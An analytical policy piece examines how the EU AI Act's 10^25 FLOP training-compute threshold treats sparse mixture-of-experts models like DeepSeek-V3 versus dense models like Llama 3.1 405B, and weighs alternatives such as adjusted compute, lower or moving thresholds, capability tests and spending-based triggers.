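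Neutrality in outcome matters if lawmakers care about capability rather than compute itself, as they evidently do in the European Union. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) according to their capabilities. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents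 and keep the model secure.

### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count a model's training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers add up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples they discard. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a parent model whose answers they distil. They can also leave out recomputation done to save memory, which helps keep the count neutral between sparse and dense models because sparse models are more likely to need it. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision.

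Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. One of the two methods in the guidelines works from the architecture:

training compute = number of full passes × operations per full pass

For "some dense" large language models, the Commission approximates this as 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The restriction to dense models is essential. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives

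6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is six times the threshold. With the 37 billion active parameters, the figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The guidelines have no shortcut for sparse models, but the general method gives the right answer because an idle expert performs no operations. Using active parameters in the formula is a fair approximation. Counting V3's attention more carefully gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴, only 12% more.

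The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

In the Commission's examples, utilisation is 50% and an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. V3's training took 2.79 million chip-hours on a closely related chip, so these figures give 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Peak speed doubles for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used, which raises the estimate to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just short of the threshold and three times the compute implied by the model's design. With the original 16-bit speed, the same assumptions overstate Llama 3.1 405B's compute by about 45%. A provider that measures its own utilisation avoids these errors. Borrowing a utilisation figure is riskier for sparse models than for dense ones, because sparse models spend a smaller share of their training time on matrix multiplication.

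Dense models also shaped the Commission's reasoning about compute. It favours a compute threshold partly because training compute is typically proportional to parameters times training examples, so one number can represent both. The factor is about 6 for a dense model but 0.33 for V3, using total parameters. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a language model is general-purpose, based on eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Ling-mini-beta, Ant Group's sparse test model, has 17.5 billion total parameters but used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of that threshold. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if someone finds that it is good at a wide range of tasks.

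### How far apart equal models can fall

Suppose lawmakers had in mind the capability of a dense model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. A sparse model with a compute multiplier of m reaches that capability with 10²⁵/m FLOP. The table uses three estimates of m from earlier sections: 1.7 for a design with 8 full-sized experts, 7 from Ant Group's direct test, and 14.5 from Ant Group's scaling law extrapolated to 10²⁵ FLOP.

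| Multiplier | Sparse model that equals a dense one at 10²⁵ FLOP | Dense model that equals a sparse one at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 14.5 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 1.45 × 10²⁶ |

Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer of sparse models would reach the capability the threshold is meant to capture about 5 months before reaching the threshold itself if the multiplier is 1.7, 17 months before if it is 7, and 23 months before if it is 14.5.

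However, the threshold doesn't have to represent a dense model's capability. Article 51 names no reference architecture, and the models that Heim and Koessler listed as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024 included GPT-4, whose design OpenAI has not published. If lawmakers had sparse models in mind, the threshold suits sparse models and is too strict for dense ones. With a multiplier of 7, the developer of a dense model would have to notify the Commission at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the model would need 7 × 10²⁵ to match the sparse reference model. The multiplier measures how unequally the threshold treats the two kinds of model, but which kind it treats wrongly depends on the capability it was meant to mark.

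### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B against the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold. V3 did as well or better on most tests, so a rule that was neutral in outcome would have put both models on the same side. The gap survives reinforcement learning too. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so R1's total is V3's pretraining plus its own reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI put at 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the first phase. That makes about 3.9 × 10²⁴ for one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. (Both V3 and Llama were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.)

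It is less clear that sparsity explains the unequal treatment. Qwen2.5-72B is dense, matched Llama overall and used about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold also separates two dense models of similar capability. A dense version of V3 with the same data and training methods would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if it needed at least 3 times V3's compute. The comparison between V3 and Llama is compatible with anything from about 2 to 9 times, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the dense version could also have fallen below the threshold. V3 and Llama are good evidence that the threshold treats similarly capable models differently, but only moderate evidence that architecture is the reason.

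### Reaching models below the threshold

The Commission can still apply the strict rules to a sparse model below 10²⁵ FLOP by designating it as a model with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to Heim and Koessler, the criteria include the number of parameters, the quantity and quality of training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, capabilities, the number of registered end users and reach among businesses, which is presumed at 10,000 registered business users. V3 has more total parameters than Llama, but Llama used more compute, so these two criteria rank the models in opposite orders. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a law firm's copy of the provision, the Commission can also amend the list, so it could add the activation ratio without new legislation.

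Designation by the Commission works differently from the presumption that applies above the threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and its obligations start immediately, which may be before training ends. A provider whose model stays below the threshold has no duty to notify, because compute thresholds are the only triggers for notification until the Commission adopts others. Its obligations start only when the Commission tells it of the designation. The Commission must therefore find the model and justify designating it, and by then it is too late for precautions that would have been useful during training.

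The Commission learns about a model's architecture mainly when its provider wants to leave the strict class. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the guidelines strongly advise it to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters along with its benchmark results. The developer of a dense model that gained little capability for its compute could use this route, but the developer of an unusually efficient sparse model just below the threshold has no reason to volunteer the same information.

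Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, published in the spring of 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that many models had probably exceeded the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks. Out-Law pointed out that the growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek is a reason to lower it.

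The Commission has done neither, and its July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the official text of Article 51 as of 27 July still has that figure, with no amendment marked. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

### The case for compute as a first filter

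Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny. A regulator can't thoroughly test every model, so it needs an inexpensive way to exclude the great majority. Developers know their training compute before they begin, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Requirements should match the quality of the evidence. A crude measure can justify notification and testing, and the test results should decide which costly safeguards are necessary. The EU already regulates large online platforms this way, requiring a risk assessment once a platform reaches 45 million monthly users.

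On this view, the threshold doesn't need to treat dense and sparse models alike, provided that the later tests do. A dense model caught by the threshold can be released once the tests show that it is weak. Heim and Koessler also think that architecture and training algorithms affect capability much less than the amount of compute does. This is right when models differ by several orders of magnitude in compute. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a multiplier of 3 or even 7 changes the ranking of few models, but near the threshold it determines which models are caught.

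This argument works better for models the filter catches by mistake than for models it misses. If the threshold is meant to represent a dense model's capability, nearly all the errors due to sparsity are misses, and a missed model gets no closer look unless the Commission designates it. A filter followed by a second test should err towards catching too many models. Because post-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times the pretraining compute, Heim and Koessler say regulators could set the threshold an order of magnitude lower as a safety buffer. A factor of 10 would also cover most estimates of the compute multiplier from sparsity, but not sparsity and better post-training together.

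Their case is stronger now in one respect. In mid-2024 they put frontier training runs at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute has kept growing fourfold a year, the range is now about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷. Even if sparsity cut the compute needed by a factor of 14.5, a sparse model would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a dense one at the bottom of that range, still above the EU's threshold. Sparsity alone is therefore unlikely to keep a frontier model under that threshold today, as it could have in 2024. However, compute growth isn't smooth (GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5), and other efficiency gains add to sparsity's.

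### The case that compute is too loosely tied to risk

Sara Hooker takes the opposite position in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that training compute does not reflect capability gained after training, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or choosing the best of many answers.

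Sparsity supports Hooker's side. Estimates of its multiplier for large models still differ by nearly an order of magnitude, and if the multiplier grows with scale, a correction that is right this year will be wrong for next year's models. Sparse models can also take more reasoning steps for the same money, which widens the gap with dense models in a way a training-compute threshold can't measure.

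Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They accept much of its premise, calling compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute is imperfectly related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They expect any weakening of the relationship to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

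DeepSeek-V3 fits poorly with that expectation, because it came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Much of the gap in compute is between two dense models, though, so a threshold adjusted only for architecture would still have been out of date. The disagreement depends mainly on how heavily a regulator relies on the threshold. Hooker's objection is strong if the threshold settles which models are dangerous, but much weaker if it only prompts a review. The EU's rule falls in between, because the provider can contest the presumption but must carry out the duties in the meantime.

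### Adjusting compute for architecture

The most direct remedy is to multiply a sparse model's FLOP by its compute multiplier and compare the result with the threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss a broader version called effective compute, which counts all algorithmic improvements. They advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed performance measure to base it on, an outsider would need confidential information to check it, and nobody can calculate it reliably before training. They think it suits companies better than regulators, for example in deciding when to run safety tests.

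To adjust the threshold for sparsity alone, a regulator would need to know a design's multiplier at the scale of the actual training run. The next table applies four published estimates of this multiplier to DeepSeek-V3.

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | V3's adjusted compute (FLOP) | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' upper bound for sparsity | 2 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Below |
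| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 full-sized experts at 10²² FLOP | 3.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| O'Neill and colleagues' square-root formula | 4.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Tian and colleagues' law for a design like V3's | about 12 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The Commission expects FLOP estimates to be accurate within 30%, but these multipliers differ by a factor of 6. A provider could therefore cite published research to argue that its model falls above or below the threshold.

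O'Neill and colleagues' formula is the easiest to turn into a rule, because it gives

adjusted compute = 6 × tokens × √(active parameters × total parameters)

and every provider knows these three numbers. It rests on three Qwen models, however, which is too little for a legal test. A regulator could also use a range. The adjusted figure should be at least the ordinary FLOP count, provided that sparsity doesn't make the model worse. It should be at most 6 × total parameters × tokens if, as Krajewski and colleagues assumed, a sparse model can't beat a dense one with the same total parameters and training text. For V3, the range is 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵. That is too wide to settle the model's status, but a total-parameter figure above 10²⁵ could be a reason to ask the provider for test results.

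Developers could supply better estimates from their own experiments, and a regulator could require them to. But a company whose last few models were all sparse may have no recent dense models to compare them with. Even a perfect correction for sparsity would not remove other differences between models, such as the one between Llama and Qwen2.5-72B.

### Lowering or moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold for all models would require only an upper estimate of the multiplier. With a multiplier of 7, the threshold would be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, low enough to have covered V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The evidence can roughly support an upper estimate, because few estimates of the multiplier at or below 10²⁵ FLOP exceed 20. The rule still wouldn't treat dense and sparse models alike, since it would cover dense models with far less capability than intended, but those errors are easier to correct.

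The drawback of a lower threshold is that it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. If the count doubled again with the next tenfold reduction, a threshold of 1.4 × 10²⁴ would cover about 300. The number could easily be higher, because many more developers can afford small runs. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, so each member would have about eight models to follow.

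A separate, lower threshold for sparse models would cover fewer models, but the regulator would have to choose one multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly V3's count, so a small change in how DeepSeek counted attention would determine whether V3 was above or below it. The regulator would also have to define a sparse model, and the activation ratio can take any value. The best of Li and colleagues' designs kept 20% of their parameters active, while recent frontier designs keep 4% or 5%, so a single multiplier would be too large for some sparse models and too small for others.

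Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying an order of magnitude below the largest training run to date. It needs no multiplier, only an accurate record of the largest runs, which notifications can provide. It also fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models and so rises over time. Because most frontier models are now sparse, sparse models would in effect set the threshold. It would treat them fairly evenly, apart from differences between designs that may be worth a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. The threshold would be too low for the capability of dense models, but few developers still train dense models at that scale.

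A threshold that rises with the frontier would not track a fixed danger, however. If a certain level of hacking skill, for example, is a threat whoever has it, the threshold should fall over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach that level with less compute each year. Heim and Koessler note that the same progress also lets more small developers reach any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They regard these opposing reasons as a dilemma. Knowing the multiplier exactly would not resolve it, because the choice is about how much risk and paperwork to accept.

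### Testing capability directly

Under a capability test, a sparse and a dense model with the same score get the same treatment, and no one needs to know the multiplier. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities already calls for evaluation with "indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission has the power to specify them.

The regulator would need access to the model, a set of tests, a standard way of running them and a passing score. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported different scores for the same Llama model, which shows how much standard settings matter. The choice of tests can also favour one architecture, since a test of factual recall would probably rate sparse models higher than a broader set of tests would. Heim and Koessler add that proving a model lacks an ability is hard, because small changes in a prompt can greatly change the answers. The Commission acknowledges in its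 guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent.

Tests can't replace compute altogether, mainly because a developer can't test a model before training it, and some duties, such as guarding the weights against theft, are most useful if they begin early. The guidelines let providers submit benchmark forecasts based on scaling analyses. For a sparse model, such a forecast again depends on the multiplier, because a forecast from a dense scaling law would be too low, and one from a sparse law depends on which law the provider picks.

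Pretraining loss on a fixed, secret text would be a compromise. Heim and Koessler rate loss as a better guide to risk than compute and equally hard to manipulate, though somewhat harder to measure. It also seems fairly neutral between architectures, because Ivanov's formula fitted open models well without a term for sparsity. A regulator would have to choose the text carefully, since Qwen2.5-72B's loss on The Pile was much higher than its other results would suggest. Pretraining loss would also miss any capability added later by reinforcement learning, so a low loss could justify further tests, but a high loss couldn't rule out a capable model.

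### Regulating the developer

A law could instead apply to companies, such as every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI in a year, and cover all their advanced models. The regulator would need financial accounts rather than FLOP counts. A company's sparse and dense models would be treated alike, because the multiplier wouldn't affect which ones are covered.

To avoid the FLOP threshold's bias, a spending threshold would have to use the company's total spending, not the cost of a training run. At the $1.80 per GPU-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, training cost about $5 million for DeepSeek-V3 and about $55 million for Llama 3.1 405B, so a threshold on the cost per run would have the same bias. Total spending also covers staff, experiments and failed runs, which depend less on the final model's architecture.

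A company-wide trigger would instead cover minor models from large companies and miss strong models from small ones. Sparsity makes such misses more likely because it reduces the money needed to reach a given capability. A regulator could lower the spending threshold to allow for this, but the right reduction depends partly on the compute multiplier. A trigger based on the number of users, which the EU already considers in designations, would cover a small company's model once it became popular. DeepSeek's app would have qualified quickly in 2025, but only after its release.
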